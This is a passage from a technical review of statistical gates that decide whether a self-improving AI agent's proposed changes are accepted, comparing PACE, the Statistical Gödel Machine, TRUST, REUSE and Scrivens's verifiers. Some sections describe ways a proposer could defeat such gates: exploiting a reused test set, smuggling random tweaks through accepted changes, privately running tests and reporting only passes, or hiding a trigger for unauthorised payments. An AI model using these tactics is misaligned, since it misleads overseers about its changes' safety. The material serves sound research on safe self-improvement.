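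Dividing one by the highest wealth so far also gives a p-value, the more familiar measure of how surprising a result would be under the null hypothesis. This p-value remains valid at any time. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) proposed p-values with this property for companies whose staff watch experiments on a live dashboard.

### Choosing the size of the bet

The 5% guarantee holds for any bet up to the gambler's whole wealth, as long as the gate sets it before the result is known. But the size of the bet strongly affects power. Suppose a candidate wins 60 of 100 differing tasks. It is probably better than the incumbent, but if the gambler bets half of the current wealth on each task, the wealth ends at 1.5⁶⁰ × 0.5⁴⁰, or about 0.03. If the gambler bets one fifth each time, it ends at about 7.5.

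With a bet of one half, wealth tends to shrink unless the candidate wins more than about 63% of the tasks on which the two versions differ. A candidate below that level can reach a wealth of 20 only through an early run of luck, and further testing makes acceptance less likely. Many worthwhile changes would fail this way. For example, a change that fixes 15 tasks and breaks 10 wins only 60%.

Wealth grows fastest when the bet is 2p − 1, where p is the share of differing tasks that the candidate wins. The 85% candidate wins two-thirds of them, so its best bet is one third. Each win then multiplies the wealth by 4/3 and each loss by 2/3, the same factors as in Wald's ratio. With this bet, the wealth would reach 20 after about 350 tasks on average, compared with about 510 for a bet of one half.

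Although p isn't known in advance, the gate can adjust its bet as results come in, using only earlier results. It can also divide its starting wealth between several bets. If half goes into a series of one-half bets and half into a series of one-third bets, a candidate with two losses needs 12 wins, one more than with one-half bets alone. Ramdas and colleagues warn against ever betting everything, because a single loss would reduce the gate's wealth to zero and no later evidence could restore it.

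If the gate sets a maximum number of tasks in advance, it can also use a lower threshold. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to calculate one, though the guarantee may fail if testing continues past the maximum.

To protect the guarantee, the gate must run the tasks in random order and carry the wealth over if it tests the same candidate again. Without random order, the proposer could gain an early lead by putting its best kind of task first. Resetting the wealth to 1 after a poor start would give the candidate a second 5% chance of passing by luck.

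### How PACE performed

ZayxShawn tested PACE on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, all very small by current standards. The agents solved grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K set, and a separate model proposed one change to their instructions in each round. The gate reused the same 40 problems throughout a run, accepting a candidate if the wealth reached 20 and rejecting it if the problems ran out first. ZayxShawn then scored each accepted change on 120 fresh problems, and counted the acceptance as false if the score did not rise and harmful if it fell.

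In the first experiment, the agent started with a harmful instruction that the proposer could remove for a large gain. ZayxShawn ran this five times for each of the two larger models. The second experiment, run three times per model, had no large improvement to find, but scores still varied by chance because the agents' answers were partly random.

| Experiment | Model size | Gate | Changes accepted per run | False acceptances | Change in accuracy (points) |
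|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain available | 1.5 billion | Keep-if-better | 3.4 | 42% | +57 |
| | | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | +57 |
| | 3 billion | Keep-if-better | 3.0 | 30% | +54 |
| | | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | +74 |
| No large gain available | 0.5 billion | Keep-if-better | 20.7 | 82% | −5 |
| | | PACE | 0.3 | 33% | 0 |
| | 1.5 billion | Keep-if-better | 15.3 | 72% | −3 |
| | | PACE | 0.3 | 33% | −1 |
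| | 3 billion | Keep-if-better | 13.3 | 100% | 0 |
| | | PACE | 0 | none accepted | 0 |

In the first experiment, 33% of the changes that keep-if-better accepted for the 1.5-billion-parameter model were harmful, compared with 10% for the 3-billion-parameter model. PACE accepted only the planted improvement and used about 18% fewer evaluations because it could stop early. The 20-point difference in accuracy for the 3-billion-parameter model is less certain, because results under keep-if-better varied by about 30 points between runs.

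The pattern was similar on a second set of arithmetic problems and on multiple-choice science questions, again with three runs each. When no large gain was available, keep-if-better accepted 12 to 16 changes per run, 67% to 93% of them false, while PACE accepted none.

These results show that keep-if-better accepts many useless changes, but they are weak evidence for PACE in particular. In the first experiment, an ordinary paired test with a fixed sample did just as well, because the planted gain was so large. In the second, a gate that rejected everything would have matched PACE. The false acceptance rates are also estimates, since a small real gain may not show up in a score on 120 problems.

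PACE is more likely to miss smaller improvements. When ZayxShawn planted a weaker instruction, whose removal raised the score by about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points on average and keep-if-better gained 18, though 17% of the changes that keep-if-better accepted were harmful. The gain in the running example is only 5 points. With 40 tasks and a bet of one half, PACE would accept the 85% candidate only about 1% of the time, because the two versions would typically get different results on just six tasks and PACE requires at least eight wins.

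### Whether stricter gates produce better agents

Wang and colleagues found that paired testing had large benefits on bigger and more recent models. They used an existing system to propose edits to an agent's written instructions, and compared that system's keep-if-better gate with their own paired test, which uses a fixed sample. They tried four models on five sets of tasks, with equal budgets. With keep-if-better, accepted edits to an agent running on DeepSeek-V4 broke 42.8% of the questions about office documents that it could already answer, while those accepted by the paired test broke none. The paired test led to a higher final score in all 20 combinations of model and task set, by 8.7 points on average. Comparing results task by task accounted for 6.2 points of that gain, and requiring statistical significance added the other 2.5. The published scores have no error bars, so some of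 the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Hu and Tang found the opposite on one of their tasks, sorting questions by type. Agents using McNemar's test at the 5% level finished 7.4 points below those using keep-if-better with one model and 12.3 points below with another. Early rewrites of the instructions were usually real improvements on this task, so a strict gate with few test questions rejected many good changes. In their early runs, Hu and Tang also saw losses with keep-if-better like those ZayxShawn reported. They did not see them in a larger follow-up planned in advance, which did not include PACE.

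A strict gate therefore seems most useful when many proposals do damage and the test is large enough to detect the good ones. But a large test can be slow when each task takes a long time. Sengupta built a paired gate for a software-repair agent, designed to allow continuous checking, but left it out of the live experiments because it would have taken too long.

### One decision at a time

The guarantee behind PACE covers only one candidate. If the agent proposes 100 useless changes and tests each at the 5% level, the gate may accept five of them on average. To prevent this, the agent needs an error budget for the whole run.

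Even for one decision, the guarantee assumes that the gate did not use the test tasks to choose the candidate. Hu and Tang point out that the guarantee fails if the gate picks the best of several candidates on the same tasks or reuses the tasks in later rounds. PACE's experiments reused their 40 problems, and ZayxShawn relies on the measured results, not the theorem, to show that the gate still works under reuse.

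## Limiting errors over a long series of changes

If an agent tests 100 worthless changes at the 5% level each, it will accept five of them on average. If the tests are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Limiting the error rate of each test to 5% therefore doesn't guarantee the quality of the final agent.

### Three promises a gate can make

A gate can limit the chance of error in each decision, the chance of at least one false acceptance in the whole run (the *familywise error rate*), or the expected share of acceptances that are false (the *false discovery rate*).

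Suppose an agent proposes 100 candidates. Ten are as good as the 85% candidate in the running example, and the other 90 are no better than the incumbent. The gate runs each candidate and the incumbent on the same 360 tasks.

| Promise | Level of each test | Real improvements accepted | Worthless changes accepted | Chance of at least one false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most a 5% chance of error per decision | 0.05 | 8 | 4.5 | 99% |
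| At most a 5% chance of any false acceptance | 0.0005 | 2 | 0.05 | 4% |
| About 10% of acceptances false | 0.006 | 5 | 0.5 | 42% |

For safety, the right limit is on the chance of making any false acceptance. A change that lets the agent make payments without permission is harmful however many good changes are accepted alongside it. Sengupta also prefers this limit, because an accepted edit may be irreversible. A limit on the share of acceptances that are false is too loose here. Under a 10% limit, a proposer that gets 90 easy, good changes accepted can also get ten bad ones accepted. The share is also an average over runs, so a gate could meet the 10% limit while accepting only bad changes in one run out of ten, provided it accepted only good ones in the other nine.

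For ordinary performance, a limit on the share makes more sense. A useless change to the format of the agent's notes does little harm, and the gains from other changes can make up for it. Under the stricter promise, this agent would miss three of the five improvements available to it.

A gate can provide both guarantees at once, with a strict limit for safety and a looser one for the task score. It then needs a separate definition of false acceptance for each. For the task score, a false acceptance means accepting a candidate that is no better. For safety, it means accepting a candidate that breaks the safety limit, even if it solves more tasks.

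### The Statistical Gödel Machine

The Statistical Gödel Machine, which Wu and colleagues first published in 2025 and revised in 2026, limits the chance of any false acceptance. They acknowledge that Feng, Emerson and Simon had already done this in 2021 for updates to medical software. The gate has an error budget δ for the whole run and works as follows:

1. The proposer searches freely and may screen its ideas on development data.
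2. The gate freezes the chosen candidate, the incumbent, the score, the sampling rule and the test.
3. It gives the attempt a number, k, and deducts a level αₖ from the budget before it sees any results.
4. It runs both versions on fresh data and accepts the candidate only if the test passes at level αₖ. Otherwise the incumbent stays.
5. It records the attempt and never refunds the level, even if the test failed or crashed. Restarting the program does not reset k.

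The proof that this works is short. Take everything that happened before attempt k as given. The candidate and the incumbent are then fixed, so the candidate either is better or is not. If it is not, a valid test on fresh data accepts it with probability at most αₖ. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so

probability of any false acceptance ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ

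The attempts do not have to be independent, so the proposer may learn from earlier results. If the definition of the score stays the same throughout, then with probability at least 1 − δ every accepted change is a real improvement, so the agent's true score never falls.

One way to divide a budget of 0.05 is to set the kth level to αₖ = 0.05/[k(k + 1)]. Because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the first k levels add up to 0.05 × [1 − 1/(k + 1)], which stays below 0.05 however long the run lasts.

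| Attempt | Level | Wealth an e-process must reach | Tasks needed for an 80% chance of accepting the 85% candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 40 | 460 |
| 2 | 0.0083 | 120 | 620 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 2,200 | 1,020 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 202,000 | 1,630 |
| 1,000 | 0.00000005 | 20 million | 2,250 |

The last column uses the large-sample paired test, which needs about 360 tasks at the 5% level. Between the first attempt and the hundredth, the level falls by a factor of about 5,000, but the number of tasks needed rises only by a factor of 3.5. An operator who knows there will be at most 100 attempts can instead give each one a level of 0.0005. This level is stricter than the schedule in the table for the first nine attempts and more lenient from the tenth.

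The budget is a much bigger problem for a gate that cannot get more data. Wu and colleagues calculated this for a candidate that wins 55% of its comparisons with the incumbent, with at most 512 comparisons per attempt. Their e-process test would accept it 28.7% of the time at the 5% level, but only 4.6% of the time at the tenth attempt's level. No test could accept it more than 73.3% of the time at the 5% level, or 14.6% at the tenth attempt's level.

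### Where the budget helped and where it did not

In Wu and colleagues' integration experiment, the gate that used this budget finished with 77.7% of problems solved and no false acceptances, using 2,848 evaluations per run. A gate that tested every candidate at the 5% level, with no budget for the run, had the same results with 2,634 evaluations per run. The budget therefore brought no benefit in that experiment.

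A second experiment used artificial candidates with known effects. Each candidate produced a large gain, a small gain of 0.05, no change or a loss of 0.10. The researchers ran 2,000 trajectories of 40 rounds in each of four settings. The table shows results for the two settings in which earlier changes did not affect later proposals. The final score is the sum of all accepted gains and losses.

| Size of the large gain | Gate | Runs with a false acceptance | Runs with a harmful acceptance | Improvements accepted per run | Final score |
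|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5% per test | 3.95% | 0.05% | 5.36 | 1.30 |
| 0.25 | Budget for the run | 0.15% | 0% | 5.03 | 1.25 |
| 0.10 | 5% per test | 3.95% | 0.05% | 1.30 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | Budget for the run | 0.15% | 0% | 0.32 | 0.03 |

The budget sharply reduced false acceptances, but in each setting at least 98.7% of the reduction came from runs whose only errors were accepting changes with no effect. Without the budget, at most one run in 2,000 accepted a harmful change. When the large gain was 0.10, the budget reduced the agent's progress by three-quarters to prevent false acceptances that almost never lowered its score.

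The per-test gate did well partly because few candidates with no effect reached the test. About 12 of the 40 candidates in a run had no effect, and only about four of those passed the initial screen. The test was also stricter than its nominal 5%, since the results imply that it accepted roughly 1% of the candidates with no effect. If several hundred such candidates had reached the test, it would almost certainly have accepted at least one without a budget. The number of improvements was low partly because the e-process used a fixed bet of one-fifth, which was too large for gains of 0.10 or less.

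The third experiment trained an image classifier on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. The first attempt, at level 0.025, tested the lower learning rate that raised accuracy by 11.9 points. The candidate alone was right on 3,941 of the 25,000 sampled comparisons and its parent alone on 954, so the gate accepted the candidate. The system then trained three new versions from the accepted one. The best gained 0.43 points on development images, but the gate rejected it because it won 401 comparisons and lost 405. On 12,804 previously unused images, the rejected version was only 0.04 points better than its parent.

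Each of these tests took about half a minute, compared with 70 minutes to train each round's candidates, so getting strong evidence added little time. However, a plain 5% test would have led to the same two decisions, and two attempts show little about how a budget performs over a long run.

### Limiting the share of bad acceptances

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, propose a gate called TRUST that limits the share of bad acceptances. They count an acceptance as bad only if the agent's true score falls by at least a tolerance ε, and they define

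false evolution rate = expected value of (accepted changes that lose ε or more) / (all accepted changes)

A run that accepts nothing counts as zero. TRUST starts with a budget q, deducts a charge in each round, and sets the level of the test by

level = charge × (changes accepted so far + 1)

Splitting q = 0.30 evenly over 30 rounds gives each round 0.01. The first candidate is therefore tested at level 0.01, and its e-process must reach 100. After four acceptances, the same 0.01 share gives a level of 0.05, so the e-process only has to reach 20.

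The guarantee follows from the formula. Suppose the gate wrongly accepts a change after R earlier acceptances. The run will end with at least R + 1 acceptances, so this change makes up at most 1/(R + 1) of them. Its expected contribution to the false evolution rate is therefore at most level/(R + 1), which is the charge. The charges never add up to more than q, so the false evolution rate never exceeds q.

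TRUST therefore becomes more lenient as the agent succeeds, while the Statistical Gödel Machine becomes stricter with every attempt. Leniency after success helps the search for improvements continue when the test measures ordinary performance. It would be dangerous in a safety test, because a proposer could first get easy changes accepted and then submit a risky one when the test is weaker.

Before each test, a language model can also adjust the charge based on the proposed change and the record of earlier rounds. Bad advice wastes budget but cannot break the guarantee, because the total is still limited to q. In one comparison, the final score was 44.9% with this advice and 43.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

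Gao and colleagues tested TRUST with two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. The tasks were questions that require facts from several articles, reading problems that involve arithmetic, and programming problems. The researchers ran each of the six combinations of model and task type five times, with 30 rounds per run. They judged every accepted change on 300 separate examples and counted it as false if it failed to raise the score.

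| Gate | Average gain (points) | Accepted changes that were false | Average largest fall during a run (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-if-better | 23.6 | 45.6% | 5.0 |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 0.01 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, using the simple confidence bound | 2.8 | 0% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 0.05 |

TRUST made clearly fewer false acceptances than keep-if-better, but its advantage in final gain was small, and keep-if-better finished higher in two of the six combinations. Every gate that accepted many changes produced large gains, because the researchers had planted weaknesses in the starting agent.

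The Statistical Gödel Machine's poor result is mainly due to its small tests, which used at most 40 examples. With so few examples, the simple confidence bound subtracts 32 points from the measured gain at the first attempt and 52 at the thirtieth, even with a generous budget of 0.5, so very few candidates could pass. TRUST, by contrast, used a tolerance of 10 points, which in effect added 10 points to every candidate's measured gain.

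That tolerance also makes the formal guarantee weak. With these settings, TRUST guarantees only that, on average, no more than 30% of accepted changes lose 10 points or more, though its measured performance was much better. On the safety measure in the running example, the same tolerance would let a single change raise the rate of unauthorised actions from 1% to almost 11%, and tolerated losses can add up over several accepted changes.

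### Reusing the same test tasks

Fresh tasks run out quickly. At the levels in the Statistical Gödel Machine's schedule, ten attempts would need about 8,200 tasks in total for each to have an 80% chance of accepting the 85% candidate, and a hundred attempts would need about 140,000. Most agents therefore reuse one test set, and a proposer that learns from the results can exploit chance features of that set.

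Suppose the test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the incumbent guesses at random. The proposer submits 100 candidates, each with its own fixed set of random guesses, and sees their scores. By luck, some score 52% and others 48%. The proposer reverses the answers of every candidate that scored below half, then combines all 100 by majority vote. The combined candidate will score about 60% on this test but only 50% on new questions. The Statistical Gödel Machine's schedule allows a worthless candidate to pass at the 101st attempt about five times in a million, but this one would pass about half the time. The calculation behind the schedule assumes that nobody used the test questions to build the candidate.

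This problem arises in TRUST's experiments because each round drew its 40 examples from the same 200. To compensate, the gate requires stronger evidence from examples it has used before, and the operator chooses the size of this correction. The guarantee depends on the correction being large enough, but Gao and colleagues give no way to calculate the size needed. In one of the six combinations, the share of false acceptances was 23% with no correction, 10% with the correction used in the main experiments and zero with one three times as large.

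Another approach is to limit what the proposer learns. The Ladder, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt introduced in 2015 for machine-learning competitions, publishes a new score only when it is a significant improvement. The reusable holdout, introduced the same year by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, draws on differential privacy, a way of releasing statistics that reveal very little about any single item in the data. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to self-improving agents. Under its gate, REUSE, the proposer never sees a test score and learns only whether the gate accepted each candidate.

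With one candidate per round, the first nine decisions can go 2⁹, or 512, ways. Each sequence of decisions leads the proposer to one particular tenth candidate. Someone could in principle write down that candidate before opening the test set, so an ordinary test of it is valid. Because no one can tell in advance which sequence will occur, the gate divides the budget among all 512. If the proposer saw each candidate's score on 1,000 tasks, there would be about 10²⁷ possible sequences after nine rounds, leaving hardly any budget for each.

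REUSE gives more of the budget to sequences with few acceptances, because there are fewer of them:

level = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C × Kᵖ⁺¹]

Here t is the round, p is the number of earlier acceptances, K is the number of candidates per round, and C is the number of ways to choose p of the previous t − 1 rounds. With α = 0.05, one candidate per round and two acceptances so far, the level in the tenth round is 0.05/(110 × 12 × 36), or about one in a million. REUSE uses half of that level for the decision and half for estimating the size of the gain. The 85% candidate would then need about 1,900 tasks for an 80% chance of acceptance. That is nearly twice as many as a fresh test would need at the tenth attempt, but the same 1,900 tasks can be used in all ten rounds, replacing 8,200 fresh ones.

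Even accept-or-reject decisions reveal something about the test set. Sun and colleagues construct a proposer that adds a worthless random tweak to each real improvement. The proposer sizes each improvement so that the gate accepts only if the tweak happens to suit the test questions. After enough acceptances, it submits all the accepted tweaks together, without any real improvement. They prove that a broad class of gates will almost certainly accept this candidate unless the required evidence increases as acceptances accumulate.

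REUSE was tested on a program that predicts the type of tree cover on a piece of land. In each of 200 rounds, a small Qwen model proposed up to eight changes to the program. The test set had either 2,000 or 10,000 examples, with 30 runs for each size, and a separate set of 50,000 examples showed whether each accepted change was a real improvement.

| Gate | Final gain, 2,000 examples (points) | False acceptances | Final gain, 10,000 examples (points) | False acceptances |
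|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best of the eight if its score is higher | 7.04 | 75 of 390 | 7.19 | 71 of 426 |
| 5% level for each candidate | 6.45 | 4 of 193 | 7.23 | 3 of 243 |
| 5% budget split evenly over 1,600 tests | 2.35 | 0 of 38 | 6.90 | 0 of 194 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 0 of 97 | 7.19 | 0 of 177 |

REUSE matched the final gain of the least careful gate with no false acceptances, but much of its advantage over the even split probably comes from screening. In the REUSE runs, the proposer developed its ideas on 20,000 separate examples, and only ideas that did well there reached the test set. In ten further runs with the smaller test set, the gate averaged 4.3 tests per run, so its levels stayed fairly lenient. When Sun and colleagues removed the screening and tested a candidate in every round, the gate accepted only one change per run with 2,000 examples and about three with 10,000.

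The test did add protection of its own. In ten runs with a deliberately weak screen, REUSE rejected all nine worthless or harmful candidates that reached it and accepted 47 real improvements. A version that skipped the test wrongly accepted six candidates.

REUSE also keeps a running lower bound on the total improvement since the start. With 2,000 examples, adding up the bounds for each accepted change guaranteed an average gain of 0.92 points, while the real gain was 7.02. Comparing the final version directly with the first guaranteed 3.10 points, because it allows for chance error once instead of at every step.

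Reusing the test did limited damage in these runs, even without such protection. With 2,000 examples, the least rigorous gate overstated its final gain by 0.43 points. Sun and colleagues note that studies of public benchmarks have also often found less overfitting than the worst-case theory allows. Test size matters a great deal, since Hu and Tang measured far larger inflation with 16 questions. The worst case is more relevant when the proposer is a capable agent that gains from passing the test.

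### What the bounds assume

All these guarantees apply to one fixed score. Suppose the gate first scores accuracy and accepts a change that raises accuracy by 5 points and lowers speed by 10. The operator then switches the score to speed, and the gate accepts a change that raises speed by 5 points and lowers accuracy by 10. Each acceptance was correct under the score in use, but the agent is now 5 points worse on both measures. A fixed score can also leave out what matters most. Wu and colleagues point out that their bound does not limit catastrophic losses, so unauthorised actions need their own budget as well as their own test.

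The test tasks must also be a fair sample of the work the agent will do. An agent that chooses its own tasks, or whose behaviour changes what users ask of it, can break this condition by adopting a change. Sengupta observes that the guarantee then lapses, although the error rate may happen to stay within the limit. Starting a new budget for each period does not solve the problem, because the tasks can change within a period too.

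Finally, the evaluator must be honest, the candidate must be unable to tamper with it, and it must record abandoned and failed attempts as well as successful ones. If an agent could privately run the first attempt's test on 20 worthless candidates and record only one that passed, it would have a 40% chance of getting a worthless change accepted, rather than the intended 2.5%, even though every result it reported was genuine.

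## Whether a limit on total risk brings improvement to a halt

A gate that keeps its total risk below a fixed limit has to make its tests stricter as the run goes on. If they become too strict for any good candidate to pass, the agent stops improving. Scrivens argues that this happens to a large class of gates, and that a gate can avoid it by proving that changes are safe.

### Two conditions that conflict

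The argument is about safety, so a false acceptance here means accepting an unsafe change. A good acceptance means accepting a safe one, whether or not it improves anything. At step n, the gate accepts an unsafe change with probability δₙ and a safe change with probability gₙ. Scrivens wants a gate that meets two conditions over an endless run:

δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite

g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + … is infinite

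The first condition leaves a real chance that the agent never accepts an unsafe change. The second rules out a gate that eventually rejects almost everything.

The gate decides from some set of measurements of the candidate. Scrivens assumes that these overlap, so that any range of readings that safe changes sometimes produce, unsafe changes sometimes produce too. A standard inequality then links the two probabilities:

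gₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β

C and β depend on how far apart the readings of safe and unsafe changes lie, and β is below 1. If the readings follow two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart, the bound holds with C = 2.72 and β = 2/3. A gate that accepts one in a million unsafe changes can then accept at most 2.7 in 10,000 safe ones, and the best possible test accepts about 0.9 in 10,000.

Scrivens shows that if δₙ shrinks in proportion to 1/nᵖ, with p above 1, the limits on gₙ add up to a finite number, so the second condition fails. The Statistical Gödel Machine uses such a schedule, with p = 2. With a budget of 0.05 and a separation of one standard deviation, a gate on that schedule would make about 0.6 good acceptances on average in an endless run, even if every proposal were safe.

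Scrivens states an exception. If δₙ = 1/(n ln² n), the total risk is still finite, but δₙ falls so slowly that the best test can in principle meet both conditions. A finite risk budget therefore does not always end improvement, even on Scrivens's assumptions. It does make improvement very slow. In a run of N steps with a total risk of B, the largest possible number of good acceptances is

N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ)

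Here Δ is the separation in standard deviations, Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With Δ = 1 and B = 1, the ceiling is 9 good acceptances in 100 steps, 33 in 10,000 and 87 in a million. A sound verifier that accepts half of all safe changes would accept 500,000 in a million steps.

### The geometric verifier

Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, built such a verifier for a simulated robot that steers around obstacles. A neural network with 240 parameters controls the robot. The gate works as follows:

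1. Run a starting version on a fixed list of 100 routes and record the margin m, the closest that the robot comes to an obstacle. Here m was 0.326.
2. Find a number L such that moving the parameters by a distance d shifts the robot's path by at most L × d. Here L was 44.6.
3. Accept a candidate only if its parameters lie within m/L of the starting version's, which here is 0.0073.

A candidate inside this ball shifts the path by less than the margin, so the robot cannot hit an obstacle on any of the listed routes. The check takes 0.01 milliseconds, while the simulations take 410 milliseconds.

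The theorem doesn't apply to the verifier, even though the verifier is also a rule that accepts or rejects a candidate based on its parameters. The theorem assumes that no region contains safe changes but no unsafe ones, and the ball is such a region. A trained classifier that happened to accept the same ball would do equally well, so the verifier's advantage comes from knowing m and L.

The robot experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. The verifier accepted all 500 proposed changes and all were safe, but Scrivens had made the changes small enough to stay inside the ball. A gate that accepted everything would have produced the same result. The classifiers in the study had judged changes about 30 times larger, and the verifier accepted none of that size. The figure of 500,000 also assumes steps small enough for half of them to land inside the ball.

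Scrivens also tried the method on GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, by changing 147,456 parameters added to it. A version counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice the starting value. All 50 random changes inside the ball were safe, and Scrivens estimates that the gate would accept 35% of safe changes. However, Scrivens only estimated L from samples, then multiplied the estimate by five for caution. This gives a radius m/L of about 97, which Scrivens capped at 2.53. Eight of 100 changes outside the ball were unsafe. If any of those eight lay within 97 of the ball's center, the estimate of L was too low and only the cap kept the gate sound. A provable value of L gives a ball with room for about 3.5 training steps.

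To go further, the agent has to verify a new version and centre a new ball on it. This worked well for a simulated robot arm with free space around it, where the margin nearly doubled and the radius grew tenfold over ten rounds. When Scrivens added obstacles, the margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 and the arm's score stopped rising after the sixth round. There were also six false acceptances in 400 checks in one of the five runs. A verifier can therefore also halt improvement if better performance lies close to the limit of what is safe.

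In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, the results depended heavily on the safety check used to verify each new centre. The model passed every check that used ten prompts but failed 20 of the 49 that used 50. Training with the 50-prompt check ended with a model that scored 0.98, although only 1.0 counted as safe and a sound gate would never leave an unsafe version in use.

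### What more evidence can do

The ceiling of 87 depends on Δ, which the formula holds fixed for the whole run. A gate can often raise it. If each reading contains independent noise, averaging 25 readings cuts the noise to a fifth and raises a separation of one standard deviation to five. The same formula then gives:

| Readings per candidate | Separation | Ceiling in 100 steps | In 10,000 steps | In a million steps |
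|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 33 | 87 |
| 4 | 2 | 37 | 430 | 2,950 |
| 9 | 3 | 75 | 2,400 | 40,000 |
| 25 | 5 | nearly 100 | 9,000 | 600,000 |

With 25 readings, the ceiling for an ordinary statistical test is higher than Scrivens's figure for the verifier. The number of readings needed grows slowly as δ shrinks. To accept half of all safe changes, the gate needs 23 readings when δ is one in a million and 50 when it is one in a trillion. A gate can meet both of Scrivens's conditions on a power-law schedule by increasing its readings in proportion to the logarithm of n.

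Repeating the test works only if the overlap comes from noise in the measurements. Suppose two candidates behave identically on every test task, but one makes an unauthorised payment whenever an invoice contains a certain phrase. Running the test 25 times will not separate them. The gate would need a different test, such as one that includes invoices with the phrase.

Scrivens's classifiers had a problem of this second kind. They took as input the candidate's parameters, or a fixed summary of them, so measuring again would have given the same numbers. All 18 versions failed Scrivens's conditions. One deep network classified every training example correctly but accepted unsafe new changes about four-fifths as often as safe ones. These results show that it is hard to tell from a network's parameters whether it will behave safely. They provide less support for the theorem, because any gate with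 a constant error rate will eventually exceed a finite risk budget.

Other results in the same study suggest that better measurements help. Scrivens compared three gates that run the candidate in simulation. With short simulations, two of them had expected totals of 17 and 54 false acceptances over 200 steps, if every proposal is counted as unsafe. With the full set of simulations, both totals fell to zero and both gates still accepted safe changes. The third gate did no better with full simulations. Scrivens discounts the two successes because these gates in effect run the computationally demanding check that a gate is supposed to replace. That objection concerns the amount of computation, which a developer might well accept for a change that affects payments.

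The theorem also may not apply to some agents, because it assumes that changes vary continuously, as weights do, whereas many agents edit text or code. Scrivens notes that the result may not hold for a discrete set of changes, or where designers restrict the agent to changes they have already verified.

### Evidence of bounded strength

The exception for slowly falling schedules relies on the tails of the bell curve, where a rare reading can be almost conclusive. Results on a fixed number of pass-or-fail tasks are never that strong, because the best a candidate can do in ten comparisons, for example, is win all ten.

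Wu and colleagues prove what follows from such a cap. Suppose that no result of an attempt is more than C times as probable for the candidate under test as it would be for a worthless one. A test that accepts a worthless candidate with probability αₖ then accepts this one with probability at most C × αₖ. Adding up over the whole run gives

expected number of acceptances ≤ C × (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + …) ≤ C × error budget

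The number of acceptances is therefore finite for every schedule with a finite total, including Scrivens's exception. With ten win-or-lose comparisons per attempt, C is at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so a budget of 0.05 allows at most 51 acceptances on average, however long the agent runs. With 512 comparisons, the limit is about 7 × 10¹⁵², which is too large to matter in practice.

Wu and colleagues stress that the theorem does not mean every system with a lifetime risk limit must stop improving. If a gate collects more evidence for later attempts, C is not fixed and the limit on improvement disappears.

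### How fast the tests must grow

The paper also gives a formula for how much evidence is enough. If the true gain is μ, the allowed probability of false acceptance is αₖ, and the gate may miss a good candidate with probability β, the number of tasks that both versions must attempt is

n = (2/μ²) × [√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β)]²

For the 85% candidate from the running example, with a gain of 5 points, a power of 80% and the schedule αₖ = 0.05/[k(k + 1)], the first test needs about 8,100 pairs of results, the tenth 13,100 and the hundredth 18,200. These figures are much higher than those for the large-sample test, but they rise just as slowly. The millionth test needs only about 37,000 pairs, 4.5 times as many as the first.

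If fresh tasks are available, the error budget slows the agent down without stopping it. A hundred tests would still need about 1.6 million pairs in total, which is too many to run if each task takes an agent an hour. The number of pairs depends far more on the size of the gain than on the schedule. Detecting a gain of 1 point would take about 203,000 pairs at the first test, 25 times as many as detecting a gain of 5 points.

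Gains usually shrink, because most scores have a maximum. If every accepted change must add at least 1 percentage point, an agent that solves 80% of its tasks can accept at most 20 more changes. Scrivens's second condition can hold forever only because it also counts safe changes that bring no improvement. For an agent with a fixed range of tasks, a long run of rejections may mean that little is left to gain.

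### A ceiling that comes from the rule

An agent can also stop improving well before that point because of how its gate treats possible losses. Cai and colleagues turn their condition on gains and regressions into a two-part rule. The candidate must add at least τ to the overall score through tasks that the incumbent fails, and its average change on tasks that the incumbent solves must not exceed a tolerance t in either direction. τ must exceed the largest loss that this tolerance allows plus a margin for estimation error.

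The rule ensures that accepted changes are real improvements, with high probability. But it can accept nothing once the incumbent's score reaches

1 − (1 − Z) × t − e

where Z is the share of tasks the incumbent fails and e is the combined error of the estimates. On pass-or-fail tasks with a tolerance of 5 points, improvement stops at 95.2% even if the estimates are perfect. With a combined error of 3 points, it stops at 92.4%.

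The reason is that the gate subtracts the full tolerated loss from every candidate's gain. Suppose the incumbent solves 96% of tasks, and a candidate fixes half of the remaining failures and breaks nothing. It gains 2 points, but the gate requires a gain of more than 0.96 × 5 = 4.8 points, and only 4 are left to gain. Cai and colleagues therefore propose a second rule that subtracts the candidate's own measured losses, plus an allowance for error. With enough data, this rule could accept the change.

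The data requirement grows as the agent nears the maximum. In the constructed cases, halving the remaining gap roughly quadruples each of the sample sizes that are enough for the second rule. There is also a proven minimum number of candidate runs for any rule, and it at least doubles when the gap halves. But this minimum is only two runs for an agent that fails 20% of tasks and has 1 point left to gain, so the result is more useful for showing how fast the requirement grows than for estimating how many runs are actually needed.

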